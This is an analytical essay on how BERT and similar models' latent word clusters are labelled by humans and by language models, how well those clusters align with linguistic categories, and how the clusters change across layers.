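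Some human labels fit only loosely. The words Dalvi and colleagues list under "activism:demonstration" include "Aggression", "Armored", "Attackers", "Ceasefire", "Cops" and "Counterfeiting". These are closer to conflict and crime, and they are all capitalized because the cluster is also labelled as containing words that begin a sentence. Under negative actions, they list "cripple", "distort", "undercutting", "underplayed", "undervalue" and also "underpins", which isn't negative but may be there because its spelling is similar. These small errors show that a label describes most members of a cluster but doesn't necessarily explain why a particular word is there.

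### Women's roles and Muslim names

Dalvi and colleagues present two clusters as signs of bias. One contains words for female relatives ("Moms", "Mothers", "Granny", "Aunt") alongside "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from the headline "Welfare staff's good housekeeping praised for uncovering disability benefits error". That headline doesn't mention anyone's sex, and "housekeeping" is a metaphor for careful administration. Dalvi and colleagues conclude that BERT associates roles such as housekeeper and nanny with women because of the text it learned from.

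The cluster is consistent with that, but also with a less troubling explanation. All these words have to do with families and households, so an annotator could reasonably have named the cluster "home" instead of "feminine". "Housekeeping" also shares most of its letters and much of its usual meaning with "housekeeper", which could be enough to place it in the cluster whatever the sex of the people involved. Knowing where the algorithm put "Dads", "Uncle" and "butler" would help decide between the two explanations, but Dalvi and colleagues do not report this. If those words are in the same cluster, it is about households. If they are elsewhere while the words for domestic jobs are grouped with the words for women, gender is a better explanation.

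The other example comes from a list of football bookings, "Bookings: Dzagoev, Schennikov, Musa, Akinfeev". The algorithm placed "Musa" in a cluster of names from one demographic group, although the other names in the list are Russian or Ossetian. Dalvi and colleagues describe the group as the Arab region in one passage and as Muslim names in another. The four men played for CSKA Moscow, and this Musa is presumably Ahmed Musa, a Nigerian. If so, "Muslim name" is right and "Arab region" is wrong. The association itself is hard to dispute here. The context gives no hint of religion or region, so the association must come from the name and what BERT learned about similar names in training.

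Musa is a common name among Muslims. This association helps BERT predict missing words, and a well-informed human reader knows it too. It becomes a problematic bias when a decision depends on it. Dalvi and colleagues likewise regard such clusters as natural in themselves but object to their use in predictions. Their example is a program that judges loan applications, which should ignore the background of the applicant's name.

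They did not test any prediction, though. One test would be to have BERT fill in the pronoun in a sentence about a housekeeper, then in the same sentence about a butler. For the loan program, one could swap the names on otherwise identical applications. The clusters still give a reason to run such tests, because if BERT's last layer separates names by religion, a program built on it can pick up the distinction even when its data has no column for religion.

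### From 279 clusters to a million labelled words

To build a dataset large enough for other researchers to use, Dalvi and colleagues searched another 2 million news sentences for more occurrences of each annotated concept. They called the dataset BERT ConceptNet (BCN).

The researchers first tried averaging the vectors in each cluster and assigning each new occurrence to the cluster with the nearest average. This did not work well, and they attributed this to the clusters' irregular, non-spherical shapes. For example, a point at the far end of a long, thin cluster may be closer to the average of a small neighboring cluster than to the average of its own.

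They then trained a logistic regression classifier, in effect a linear probe that gives a probability for each cluster. They used 90% of the annotated data for training and the remaining 10% for testing, where the classifier reached a precision of 75%. (They write that they held out 10% of the clusters, but they must mean 10% of the members, because a classifier cannot assign words to a cluster that was missing from its training data.) One error in four is a lot for a dataset, so they kept an assignment only when the classifier gave it a probability of at least 0.97. That left 997,195 occurrences. At about 20 tokens per sentence, the new text had some 40 million tokens, so about 2.5% remained after the threshold and the choice of clusters.

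Dalvi and colleagues do not report the precision after applying the threshold. It should be higher than 75% on words that belong to one of the annotated clusters. But the new text also contains many words that belong to none of them, such as prepositions, which the filter had removed before clustering, and members of the 721 unannotated clusters. If the classifier was trained only on the annotated clusters, as the description suggests, it had to assign every word to one of them. A probability of 0.97 then means that one cluster fits the word far better than the others do, which can be true even if the word belongs to none of them. The test on held-out members could not reveal this error, because every word in it belonged to an annotated cluster.

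The clusters differ greatly in size, as a selection from the published statistics shows:

| Labels, in plain words | Occurrences | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Adverb, ends in "-ly" (the largest of several such clusters) | 75,166 | 1,089 |
| Superlative adjective, ends in "-est" | 19,014 | 366 |
| Month of the year | 16,041 | 37 |
| Adjective of age, hyphenated, ends in "-year-old" | 7,847 | 251 |
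| Female, role | 5,627 | 278 |
| Muslim name, person, proper noun, capitalised | 2,748 | 106 |
| Sea animal | 1,920 | 57 |
| Character in *Game of Thrones*, capitalised | 227 | 64 |

The founding paper gives an average of 5,731 occurrences per label, which is the total divided by 174, but adverbs in "-ly" alone make up about 9% of the dataset. Training a classifier on BCN without balancing the labels will therefore give these adverbs too much weight.

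QCRI offers a larger version for download, with 219 concepts and 1.7 million labelled occurrences from 635,000 sentences. It calls the annotation semi-supervised, which is fair, since people labelled the clusters and a classifier labelled nearly all the words. A BCN label therefore means that BERT's vector for the word resembles those in a cluster to which people gave that label, but not necessarily that anyone looked at the word itself.

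### Nineteen neurons and seventy-four

As a demonstration, Dalvi and colleagues used BCN to look for neurons, or single positions in BERT's vectors, that encode a narrow concept. Their method, Linguistic Correlation Analysis, trains a linear probe for a concept, ranks the neurons by the probe's weights, and finds the smallest set of high-ranking neurons that predicts the concept about as well as all the neurons do.

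They ran it twice, once for the concept "person", with training data from the semantic tags of the Parallel Meaning Bank, and once for Muslim names. For the names, they used the 2,748 occurrences in BCN as positive examples and randomly chose an equal number of negative ones. Of these examples, 80% went into training, 10% into development and 10% into testing. Muslim names needed 19 neurons, while the broader concept "person" needed 74. Dalvi and colleagues think this suggests that BCN helps to find specialised neurons, which could be useful for controlling a model or removing bias from it.

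They call the experiment preliminary, and the comparison is less reliable than it looks. The BCN examples are occurrences that a linear classifier had already assigned with at least 97% confidence. This filter removed the hard cases, so a linear probe was bound to do well on the rest. "Person" had no such filter. The 2,748 examples also contain only 106 different names, with about 26 occurrences of each. A random split puts the same names in the training and test data, so the probe can succeed by memorising them. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks measure this problem.

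If most of the random words used as negative examples are not names, the probe can do well by recognising names in general. A better test would compare Muslim names with other names. Even a perfect result would show only that the 19 neurons are enough for a probe to recognise the concept. Dalvi and colleagues did not test whether switching the neurons off changes BERT's output.

### ChatGPT as annotator

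Three people needed a long series of judgements to label 279 clusters. BERT alone has 13,000 clusters at K = 1,000 per layer, counting the embedding layer, and other models have just as many. Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi (2023), in *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?*, therefore used ChatGPT to label the clusters. They gave it the words in a cluster, without the sentences that the human annotators had seen, and asked for a short label.

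To check the labels, Mousi and colleagues had it name the clusters that people had already annotated for BCN, and asked human judges about the results:

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Is ChatGPT's label acceptable? | yes for 90.7% |
| Is an acceptable label also precise? | precise 181, imprecise 60 |
| How does it compare with the human label in BCN? | better 82, equal 121, worse 58 |

ChatGPT's label was therefore at least as good as the human one in 78% of the comparisons. The answers to the first two questions imply that about two thirds of all its labels were both acceptable and precise. That fraction is rough because the judges did not agree well about precision (kappa is 0.34 in the results table and 0.31 in the text). The judges preferred the 2023 chatbot's label to the BCN label in nearly a third of the cases, which suggests that some of the human labels could be improved.

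ChatGPT did worse on clusters whose words share a form or grammatical role rather than a topic, and on clusters whose meaning depends on the sentences the words came from. For example, nobody could tell a list of percentages from a list of prices without the sentences, because both are lists of decimals.

Mousi and colleagues also gave ChatGPT 26 clusters that the human annotators had called uninterpretable, and it found labels for 21 of them. The annotators may have overlooked real patterns. This is plausible, because a model trained on a large part of the internet can recognize more obscure bands and place names than three annotators can. But ChatGPT could also be producing labels for any group of words it is given. One could test this by also giving it random groups of words and counting how often it answers that they have nothing in common. This control would have been useful for the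 human annotators too, but it is essential for a language model, because the model has been trained to give helpful answers to whatever people ask.

After finding ChatGPT's labels good enough, Mousi and colleagues released Transformers ConceptNet, a set of 39,000 concepts that ChatGPT had labeled. According to QCRI, the concepts come from BERT and four related models (RoBERTa, XLNet, XLM-RoBERTa and ALBERT). Each model has 13 layers, including the embedding layer, and each layer has 600 clusters. If the error rate on BCN held throughout, about 3,600 of the labels would be unacceptable. The real number may be higher, because BCN covers only BERT's last layer, and the lowest layers have many clusters based on spelling, which ChatGPT was weak at labeling.

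### How reliable are model-written labels?

A later paper, *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models* (CoCoA, 2025), confirms the weakness with form. It applies the same clustering method to models of computer code, with GPT-4o as the annotator.

With prompts tailored to code, 95.8% of the labels were acceptable. Judges preferred GPT-4o's label to the human one for 83.2% of the semantic labels but for only 38.4% of the syntactic ones, so a model-written label is more trustworthy when it names a topic than when it names a grammatical pattern. If researchers use such labels to count BERT's semantic concepts, the count will be biased upwards, much as the "semantics first" rule biased the human labels towards semantics.

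The prompt can make this worse. *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024), a follow-up that explains single predictions through latent concepts, asks a language model whether a word and a cluster share any relation, then tells it to summarise the most prominent one. The second instruction assumes that a relation exists.

A language model can give a fluent name to a statistical pattern that no person would recognise as a category. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) also addresses this danger. It builds a library of concepts with an automated annotation system, and it includes a study with human participants to check that the concepts mean something to people and are not "merely LLM-fluent". *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey that adopts Dalvi and colleagues' definition of a concept, finds that human evaluation is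 comparatively rare in work on the internal mechanisms of models.

Much of the recent evidence concerns sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each representation as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. Like clusters, features need descriptions, and researchers usually have a language model write them. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, say that these descriptions can be vague and inconsistent, and that people often have to redo them. They replace free text with a small formal language that has separate building blocks for exact wording and for meaning. Their descriptions were as accurate as ordinary ones, but shorter and more consistent. Applied to BCN, this language would make the annotator state whether a cluster is about the ending "-est" or about superlatives.

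A label can also be tested as a prediction. If a feature responds to the topic in its label, it should also respond to the same content in other words. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) tests this with paraphrases and with translations into Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic, so the script can change while the language stays the same. BERT's clusters could be tested the same way. For example, new occurrences of "whale" should land in a cluster if "sea animal" is the right label for it, but not if "seafood" is.

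An intruder test can also measure whether a group is coherent without naming it. The judge sees several examples that belong together and has to pick out one that does not. The chance score is known in advance, which provides the baseline that the BCN annotation lacks. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) uses this test on features of sparse autoencoders. On 40 features, the scores of two human judges correlated at 0.87, and those of the language model Claude Sonnet correlated with the two humans' scores at 0.86 and 0.69. On a set of 56 features, the correlation between humans and models ranged from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.84 for Claude Sonnet 3.5. Each human judged only three to five examples per feature in the smaller set, so these figures are approximate, but they suggest that people and models find the same features easy. They do not show that a model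 would name a feature correctly.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* provides the one direct measurement of how far people agree with each other about clusters. In that study, 14 annotators guessed from word clouds what a model had predicted about a film review. Their kappa was 0.59 with word clouds from a clustering baseline and 0.864 with word clouds from the study's own method. This task differs from naming a cluster, so the 0.59 can't replace the agreement figure missing from the BCN study, but it suggests that people disagree a fair amount when they interpret word clouds from clustering.

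Cluster labeling has become more careful since 2023. *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026) uses a language model with 24 billion parameters to name each cluster in two to six words. The model's input includes up to 20 of the cluster's most frequent tokens, four contexts from the text, and the ten words that the studied model most often predicts next, which is considerably more information than ChatGPT received. The study treats the names as "hypotheses for inspection" and keeps them out of the measurements it uses to find and compare concepts, although two of its summaries by category depend on them.

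## How far the clusters match linguistic categories

People can judge a few hundred clusters, but comparing all of BERT's layers, or BERT with other models, involves thousands. Dalvi and colleagues therefore also used a program to compare the clusters with existing linguistic categories. The program labels every word occurrence with its part of speech, semantic tag and other categories. A cluster *aligns with* a category if nearly all its members share that label.

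### The alignment test

The clearest formula comes from Durrani and colleagues. Let C be a cluster with |C| members and Z a human-defined concept, such as "plural noun". C aligns with Z if

(number of members of C that belong to Z) / |C| ≥ θ

Dalvi and colleagues set the threshold θ at 90%, as do Sajjad and colleagues. Durrani and colleagues set it at 95% and ignore clusters with five or fewer different words.

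Suppose a cluster contains 20 singular nouns and 20 plural nouns. The Penn Treebank has separate tags for these, and each covers only 50% of the cluster, so the cluster aligns with neither. If the researcher merges the two tags into "noun", the merged tag covers 100% of the cluster, and the cluster aligns with it. A cluster with 37 singular nouns and 3 plural nouns is 92.5% singular nouns, so it aligns with the singular noun tag at a 90% threshold but not at 95%.

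To align with a category, a cluster has to lie almost entirely inside it but doesn't have to cover much of it, so hundreds of clusters can align with the same tag. For instance, both of BERT's clusters of decimals align with "cardinal number". The number of matches therefore measures how many clusters stay within a category, but not how many the category explains.

Sajjad and colleagues print a different formula, which divides by the number of words in the human-defined class instead of the number in the cluster. Taken literally, this would mean a cluster aligns with "noun" only if it contains 90% of all the nouns in the data. If the sample had 50,000 nouns, the cluster would need 45,000 of them, but the average cluster has 250 members.

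Sajjad and colleagues cannot have used the formula as printed, at least if they counted occurrences. Two clusters cannot both contain 90% of the same class, so the 48 part-of-speech tags could match at most 48 of the 1,000 clusters in a layer, or 4.8%. Sajjad and colleagues report 13% for BERT-cased. Their example of "good" and "great" as a perfect match for adjectives also makes sense only if the formula divides by the cluster's size. The printed formula is probably a mistake, and their results are best read with the formula of Durrani and colleagues.

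The researchers in all three studies got their labels in much the same way. For part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags, they trained BERT-based taggers on hand-annotated text, then ran them on the sentences they had clustered. For WordNet and LIWC, Dalvi and colleagues looked words up in the lists. They also looked for letter sequences, or n-grams, shared by the words in each cluster, taking the most frequent sequence of two or more letters and choosing the longest if there was a tie.

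### The last layer of BERT

Dalvi and colleagues report these matches for the 1,000 clusters in BERT's last layer:

| Category scheme | Matching clusters |
|---|---|
| Part of speech | 297 |
| Capital letters | 229 |
| Semantic tags | 96 |
| CCG supertags | 87 |
| Chunking | 63 |
| WordNet | 39 |
| First word of the sentence | 35 |
| Shared letter sequence | 20 |
| LIWC | 15 |
| Suffix | 5 |

The rows overlap because a cluster of surnames, for example, can match "proper noun", "capitalised" and "person". Dalvi and colleagues don't report how many clusters match at least one scheme, but the number could be anywhere from 297 to 886, the sum of the counts.

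Names probably account for most of the part-of-speech matches. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of clusters that match on capital letters consist of named entities. At that rate, about 225 of the 229 capitalised clusters here would be names. The true number may be lower, since the 35 clusters of sentence-opening words are capitalised too and some contain ordinary words. But even without those 35, about 190 clusters would be names. Most names get the tag "singular proper noun", so they would make up well over half of the 297 part-of-speech matches. The top row of the table may therefore reflect the many names in the news sample, and BERT's tendency to keep names apart from other words, more than its grasp of grammar.

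Dalvi and colleagues then merged the part-of-speech tags into nine broad ones, and the share of matching clusters rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned coarser parts of speech but doesn't strictly follow the finer divisions.

Some rise was inevitable, because a cluster that matches a fine tag always matches the broader tag that contains it. But the size of the rise shows that around 200 clusters mix forms of a single word class, such as singular and plural nouns for food and plants, or several tenses of related verbs. BERT's last layer evidently places some words closer to other forms with a similar meaning than to unrelated words with the same ending.

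How coarse BERT's categories look depends partly on K, the number of clusters. A cluster that mixes singular and plural nouns at K = 1,000 might split into separate singular and plural clusters at K = 2,000. Dalvi and colleagues could have checked this by cutting the same clustering tree lower.

About 500 of the 1,000 clusters don't match even a merged part-of-speech class, because more than a tenth of their members fall outside the main class. Sajjad and colleagues list nine merged classes, probably the same ones: adjective, adverb, conjunction, determiner, noun, number, preposition, pronoun and verb. Since the founding study filtered out closed-class words, nearly all the clusters that do match are made up of nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs or numbers. Something other than part of speech must group the words in the clusters that don't match.

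### Seven models compared

Sajjad and colleagues ran the same test on seven 12-layer models, using English news sentences for all of them. Five of the models were trained on English: BERT-cased, BERT-uncased (which lowercases all text), RoBERTa, ALBERT and XLNet. The other two, multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R), were trained on many languages. The percentages below are averages over the layers. The "merged" columns use broader part-of-speech tags, and the last one also uses broader semantic tags.

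| Model | Any category (%) | Part of speech (%) | Part of speech, merged (%) | Any category, merged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-cased | 47.2 | 13 | 42 | 61.5 |
| BERT-uncased | 50.4 | 16 | 43 | 63.6 |
| RoBERTa | 50.1 | 18 | 43 | 62.9 |
| ALBERT | 51.6 | 17 | 42 | 64.0 |
| XLNet | 43.6 | 17 | 39 | 55.3 |
| mBERT | 66.0 | 26 | 53 | 77.7 |
| XLM-R | 72.4 | 24 | 47 | 81.0 |

The researchers summarise the result as roughly half of the clusters matching human-defined linguistic concepts. This is generous, because they count shared letter sequences as a match. For example, all the words in one cluster from BERT's second layer contain "ace", a spelling pattern with no linguistic meaning. Such sequences account for up to 48% of a model's clusters. Semantic tags match at most 16%, CCG supertags at most 14% and chunking tags at most 7%. WordNet categories match 11% to 21%, depending on the model.

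The 13% match with part of speech for BERT-cased is far below the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found, partly because the 13% is an average over layers while the 30% is for the last layer only. Their sample probably also had a larger share of names.

Models that match human categories better don't necessarily perform better. XLNet outperforms BERT on GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tasks, but has the lowest overall match of the seven models. XLNet and RoBERTa still match part-of-speech categories better than BERT-cased does, and Dalvi and colleagues found the same in their own sample. They also found that BERT matched WordNet and LIWC substantially better than XLNet and RoBERTa did. These differences between English models therefore seem fairly robust, at least for news.

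### Harder training or smaller fragments?

The multilingual models stand out in the table for their high match. Sajjad and colleagues speculate that a harder training task makes a model learn more of the finer points of language. A multilingual model has to handle many languages at once. BERT-uncased has to work without capital letters, which would help it recognise names, and it also has a higher match than BERT-cased.

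They also offer a more mundane explanation for part of the result. mBERT's vocabulary has to cover many languages, so it consists largely of short word pieces, and the tokenizer splits English words into more of them. On their data, mBERT produced 13% more pieces than BERT-cased. The extra splitting leads to more clusters based on spelling, as in BERT's lowest layers.

Fragments clearly explain some of the gap in the "any category" column. Suffixes match 1% of clusters in BERT-cased and 25% in XLM-R, which the researchers attribute to segmentation. Fragments could also explain why part-of-speech matches double, from 13% in BERT-cased to 26% in mBERT, though this is less obvious. English marks much of its grammar with endings. If a tokenizer cuts "walked" into "walk" and "ed", the word's averaged vector has something in common with the vectors of all other words cut before "ed". A cluster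 of these words will match the category of past-tense verbs, even if the model represents tense no better than BERT does. Sajjad and colleagues show a cluster of this kind, which matches both the suffix "-ed" and the chunking tag for words that open a verb phrase.

The fine tags separate forms that English distinguishes by their endings, such as "walk", "walks" and "walked", whereas the merged tag "verb" covers them all. If fragments explain the multilingual models' advantage, merging the tags should therefore shrink it. XLM-R's lead over BERT-cased does drop, from 11 points to 5, but mBERT's lead drops only from 13 points to 11, so the evidence for this explanation is much stronger for XLM-R than for mBERT.

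There is also an independent set of results, which Durrani and colleagues collected for another purpose. They studied how fine-tuning changes a model, and to have a starting point they applied the alignment test to three models before any fine-tuning. Their text was SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews. These are the percentages of matching clusters, again over the whole network:

| Scheme | BERT-cased | XLM-R | ALBERT |
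|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 17.6 | 20.6 | 20.4 |
| Semantic tags | 23.5 | 22.6 | 27.3 |
| Chunking | 27.3 | 22.1 | 32.6 |
| CCG supertags | 20.6 | 17.9 | 25.6 |

On film reviews, XLM-R leads BERT-cased by only 3 points in part of speech and trails it on the other three schemes. ALBERT, which was trained only on English, is well ahead of XLM-R on those three. If training on many languages gave a model more linguistic structure in general, one would expect XLM-R's advantage to hold on different kinds of text. The two studies differ in other ways (Durrani and colleagues use 600 clusters, the 95% threshold and a minimum cluster size), but these differences seem unlikely to lower XLM-R's scores in particular, unless many of its matches in the news data came from very small clusters.

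The fragment explanation also has a weakness. The piece counts for mBERT and BERT-cased differ by only 13%, so the two models must split most words the same way, and a doubling of part-of-speech matches is surprising. The 13% figure may understate the difference for the words that matter, since common words like "the" stay whole in both models. Sajjad and colleagues give no comparable figure for XLM-R.

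The evidence from BERT-uncased is weak. The model scores 3 points higher than BERT-cased on part of speech and 2 points higher on semantic tags, but there is only one trained copy of each, so nobody knows how much these scores would vary between training runs.

I think the harder-training hypothesis has little support so far, and that fragments explain a good part of the multilingual advantage but perhaps not all of it. Sajjad and colleagues say that more controlled experiments are necessary. A simple one would be to cluster only the words that both tokenizers leave whole. If mBERT still had twice as many part-of-speech matches, fragments could not be the reason.

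The schemes also rank differently on the film reviews, where BERT's clusters match chunking tags best and part-of-speech tags worst. From the news data, Sajjad and colleagues conclude that models encode morphological categories more than semantic ones and do not encode the syntactic hierarchy of chunking and CCG tags.

One likely cause is the choice of words to cluster. Durrani and colleagues mention determiners among the categories their clusters capture, so their sample evidently kept function words such as "the" and "a". These words nearly always open a noun phrase, so a cluster of them easily matches the chunking tag B-NP. Clusters of nouns often fail to match a single tag, because a noun like "film" can open a phrase ("film critics") or continue one ("the film"). A sample without determiners is therefore bound to produce fewer matches with chunking tags, so the order of the schemes reflects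 the sample at least as much as the model.

### Clusters that match no category

In the seven-model comparison, the share of clusters that match no linguistic category ranges from 27.6% (XLM-R) to 56.4% (XLNet), with BERT-cased at 52.8%. Dalvi and colleagues sort unmatched clusters into three kinds.

Some clusters combine existing categories. Sajjad and colleagues show one that groups countries and similar places with related adjectives. Part of it matches the semantic tag for geopolitical entities and part matches the tag for adjectives, but neither part makes up 90% of the cluster. Another cluster contains past, present and "-ing" forms of verbs with similar meanings.

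Other clusters make sense to a person but have no corresponding tag. Dalvi and colleagues give a cluster of compound words as an example. They also show one of the remaining clusters, which are uninterpretable.

A cluster can combine categories in two ways. A cluster of singular and plural nouns is a *union*, because each member belongs to one category or the other. A cluster of verbs for mental processes is closer to an *intersection*, because its members are verbs and also belong to LIWC's category for cognitive processes. Merging tags lets the test match unions, but it cannot describe intersections. If all the verbs in such a cluster were in the past tense, the test would match it to "past-tense verb" and leave out the shared meaning, which may be what brought the words together. Sajjad and colleagues call groups with this extra shared meaning novel concepts, and say that they need richer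 annotation or human judgement.

How many of the unmatched clusters are combinations? Sajjad and colleagues write that a majority can be explained by combining three predefined concepts, and refer to a table in their appendix. It gives the percentage of clusters for which a certain number of part-of-speech tags together cover 90% of the words. For four of the models:

| Tags needed | BERT-cased | XLNet | mBERT | XLM-R |
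|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 17 | 26 | 24 |
| 2 | 11 | 12 | 20 | 23 |
| 3 | 14 | 9 | 14 | 18 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 47 | 42 | 65 | 70 |

For BERT-cased, one to three tags account for only 38% of clusters. That figure includes the 13% of clusters that need only one tag and so were already matched.

The table's totals are also odd. Any cluster can reach 90% with enough tags, so each column should add up to 100% over all possible numbers of tags. If the table covered every cluster, 53% of BERT-cased's clusters would need seven or more parts of speech, which is hard to believe when 42% fit within a single merged class.

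The table may include only clusters that had already matched some scheme, such as a letter sequence or a WordNet class. Its totals of 47, 42, 65 and 70 are close to the overall shares of clusters that match any category, which are 47.2%, 43.6%, 66.0% and 72.4%. The totals for the other three models are also close, and the largest gap is 2.4 points. If so, the claim about a majority would be correct for the matched clusters, since 38 is most of 47, but not for all clusters. This is an inference from the numbers, and Sajjad and colleagues do not describe the table this way.

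The merged tags provide firmer evidence. With broader part-of-speech and semantic tags, the overall match for BERT-cased rises from 47.2% to 61.5%. About a quarter of its unmatched clusters (14.3 of 52.8 points) therefore combine closely related tags, as do about a fifth of XLNet's and nearly a third of XLM-R's. Sajjad and colleagues report the largest rise as 17 points, for BERT-uncased, but their own figures give 13.2 for that model.

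Allowing arbitrary combinations of categories could explain more clusters, but the explanations would soon become worthless. The 48 part-of-speech tags can form 1,128 pairs and 17,296 triples, so a great many clusters would fit some triple by chance. An unnatural grouping such as "adverb, cardinal number or foreign word" would count as much as a natural category such as "singular or plural noun".

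Averaged over all layers, about half of BERT-cased's clusters match no category, but human annotators found only 12.9% of the last-layer clusters they examined uninterpretable. This large gap suggests that many unmatched clusters would make sense to a person, though it can't be used to estimate reliably how many, because the two figures come from different samples and cover different layers.

### How much a match is worth

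None of the three studies reports a chance baseline, meaning the number of matches to expect from clusters unrelated to how the model organises language. Without one, it is hard to say whether 297 matches is a lot.

Part of the answer comes from simple probability. Suppose one draws words at random and asks how often at least 90% of them belong to the same category. The result depends on the size of the group and on how common the category is:

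| Words in the group | Category covers 20% of all words | Category covers 60% of all words |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 8% |
| 10 | below 0.001% | 5% |
| 20 | below 0.001% | 0.4% |

Small clusters match large categories by chance quite often, which is a good reason for the minimum size that Durrani and colleagues set. For the same reason, broad tags like "noun" are more likely to match by chance than narrow ones. There are 1,272 CCG supertags and only 48 part-of-speech tags, so we cannot tell from the 87 CCG matches and 297 part-of-speech matches which scheme is closer to BERT's own.

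Clusters of ordinary size are very unlikely to match a category by chance. The average cluster in the founding study has about 210 members, but these include repeated words, and ten occurrences of "salmon" are not ten independent pieces of evidence that a cluster consists of nouns. Even so, a random group of only 25 different words would match a category covering 60% of the vocabulary about once in 2,300 draws.

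A more demanding baseline would use clusters from something simpler than BERT. Most words have one usual part of speech, so clusters of fixed word vectors would probably match many tags too. The clusters could also come from a copy of BERT with random, untrained parameters, in which words that share pieces would still have similar vectors. Comparing BERT's score with these would show how much its training and its use of context contribute. Following the idea behind Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, researchers could also give each word a random tag while keeping each tag's real share of the data. Any matches that remained would come from repeated words and large categories.

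The threshold can also understate how well clusters match linguistic categories. A cluster in which 35 of 40 words are adjectives scores 87.5% and counts as unmatched, the same as a cluster with no pattern. Reporting the average purity for each scheme alongside the number of matches would keep this information. Durrani and colleagues tried lower and higher thresholds and found consistent patterns, so the choice of 90% or 95% probably matters little for comparisons within a study. It matters more for absolute figures such as "half of the clusters".

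Tagging errors make a strict threshold harder to meet. The part-of-speech taggers are about 97% accurate on their test data. If errors fall at random, a cluster of 40 words that truly have the same tag will almost always pass a 90% threshold, but about one in seven will fail at 95%. The failure rate is likely to be higher for film reviews, because the taggers were trained on a different kind of text.

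The errors probably aren't random, because the taggers are themselves built on BERT. When a tagger gets a word wrong, it is likely to give it the tag of words with similar BERT vectors, which tend to be in the same cluster. The labels may therefore match BERT's clusters slightly more often than human labels would. Any such bias can explain only a small part of the matches, because only 3% to 5% of tags were wrong on the test data. It also didn't give BERT an obvious advantage over the other models, since XLM-R scored far higher on the news data. Researchers could remove the doubt by clustering sentences from the Penn Treebank, where people have already checked the part of speech of every word.

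## How the concepts change from layer to layer

Dalvi and colleagues ran the alignment test on every layer of BERT to see where different kinds of clusters appear. People had annotated only the last layer, so it is unclear how many of the clusters in lower layers would make sense to a person.

The matches change a great deal between the embedding layer and layer 12:

| Category | Course through the layers | Proposed cause | Evidence for the cause |
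|---|---|---|---|
| Shared letter sequences | most at the embedding layer, then a steady fall | words share word pieces | indirect, from comparing models |
| Suffixes | peak in the lower-middle layers, then a fall | suffixes carry grammar | none, and two other models lack the peak |
| Part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags | few in the lower layers, most in the middle and upper ones | context reaches the vectors | untested |
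| Capital letters | fewest in the lower layers, then a steady rise | capitals mark names | inspection of the clusters |
| WordNet and LIWC | high at the embedding layer, falling after the middle layers | word lists ignore context | untested |
| First word of the sentence | only in the last layers | none given | none |

### How to read the curves

For each category, Dalvi and colleagues plot the number of matching clusters in each layer, divided by the category's highest count in any layer. Every curve therefore peaks at 1, whether that highest count is 400 clusters or only 10.

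Sajjad and colleagues scale their curves in the same way, which hides large differences in the raw counts. In BERT-uncased, part-of-speech tags match about 210 of the 1,000 clusters at their peak, and LIWC categories match 186. In mBERT the peaks are 389 and 65. Part of speech therefore matches slightly more clusters than LIWC in the first model and six times as many in the second, but all four curves reach the same height. Suffixes match only about 1% of BERT-cased's clusters on average, or 10 per layer, so a prominent peak in the suffix curve may come from a few dozen clusters.

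The curves show in which layer each category peaks, but not which category dominates a layer or what happens to individual clusters. If WordNet matches decrease from one layer to another, the matching clusters may have broken up, merged with others, or lost just enough members to miss the 90% threshold. *TopoAlign* (Yan, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) offers a tool that could distinguish these cases. It draws the clusters of two layers or models as two graphs and links clusters that share data points, so a user can see which groups persist, split or merge.

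### From spelling to grammar

The fall in shared letter sequences is the easiest change to explain. At the embedding layer, words that share a piece have partly the same vector. Each further layer mixes in information from the rest of the sentence, so the shared piece accounts for less and less of the result. The multilingual models split words more and have more clusters of words that share letters, which fits this explanation. If researchers clustered only unsplit words, most of the matches at the embedding layer should disappear, except among words that share letters for grammatical reasons, such as "walked" and "talked".

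Groupings by suffix persist through more of BERT's layers than groupings by arbitrary letter sequences. Dalvi and colleagues suggest that this is because suffixes often carry grammatical information. The ending "-ful" turns a noun into an adjective, while the sequence "ome" has no particular function, so keeping the "-ful" words together is more useful to a model. However, when they ran the same analysis on RoBERTa and XLNet, suffix matches fell steadily from the start. English suffixes have the same grammatical function in all three models, so the explanation is incomplete at best. BERT also has so few suffix clusters that its peak in suffix matches may not mean much.

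Part-of-speech, semantic, chunking and CCG tags depend on the sentence, and more clusters match them as the vectors gain context. Few clusters match at the embedding layer, probably because many clusters there consist of words with similar spelling, which mix nouns, verbs and adjectives. Ambiguous words also contribute. All occurrences of "walk" have nearly the same vector at this layer, so clustering can't separate the nouns from the verbs. But ambiguity can't be the main reason, because most words have one usual part of speech.

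It is also unclear how much of the later rise comes from context. Researchers could test this by shuffling the words in each sentence, running them through BERT and repeating the comparison. If the rise depends on word order and sentence structure, matches should stay low in the upper layers. If matches still rise, the increase comes mostly from information BERT stores about each word.

### Capital letters and first words

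Matches on casing become more common in the higher layers, as do matches on part-of-speech and semantic tags. Matches on shared letter sequences become less common, even though casing is also part of a word's spelling. The difference arises because over 98% of the clusters that match on casing are clusters of named entities. A cluster of footballers or German towns will match "capitalised" even if the capitals had no part in forming it, so the casing curve is best read as a curve for names.

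In the seven models of that study, 7% to 11% of clusters match casing. This range seems to include BERT-uncased, which never receives a capital letter. If so, its clusters can match only because the model recognises names from the words themselves and their contexts.

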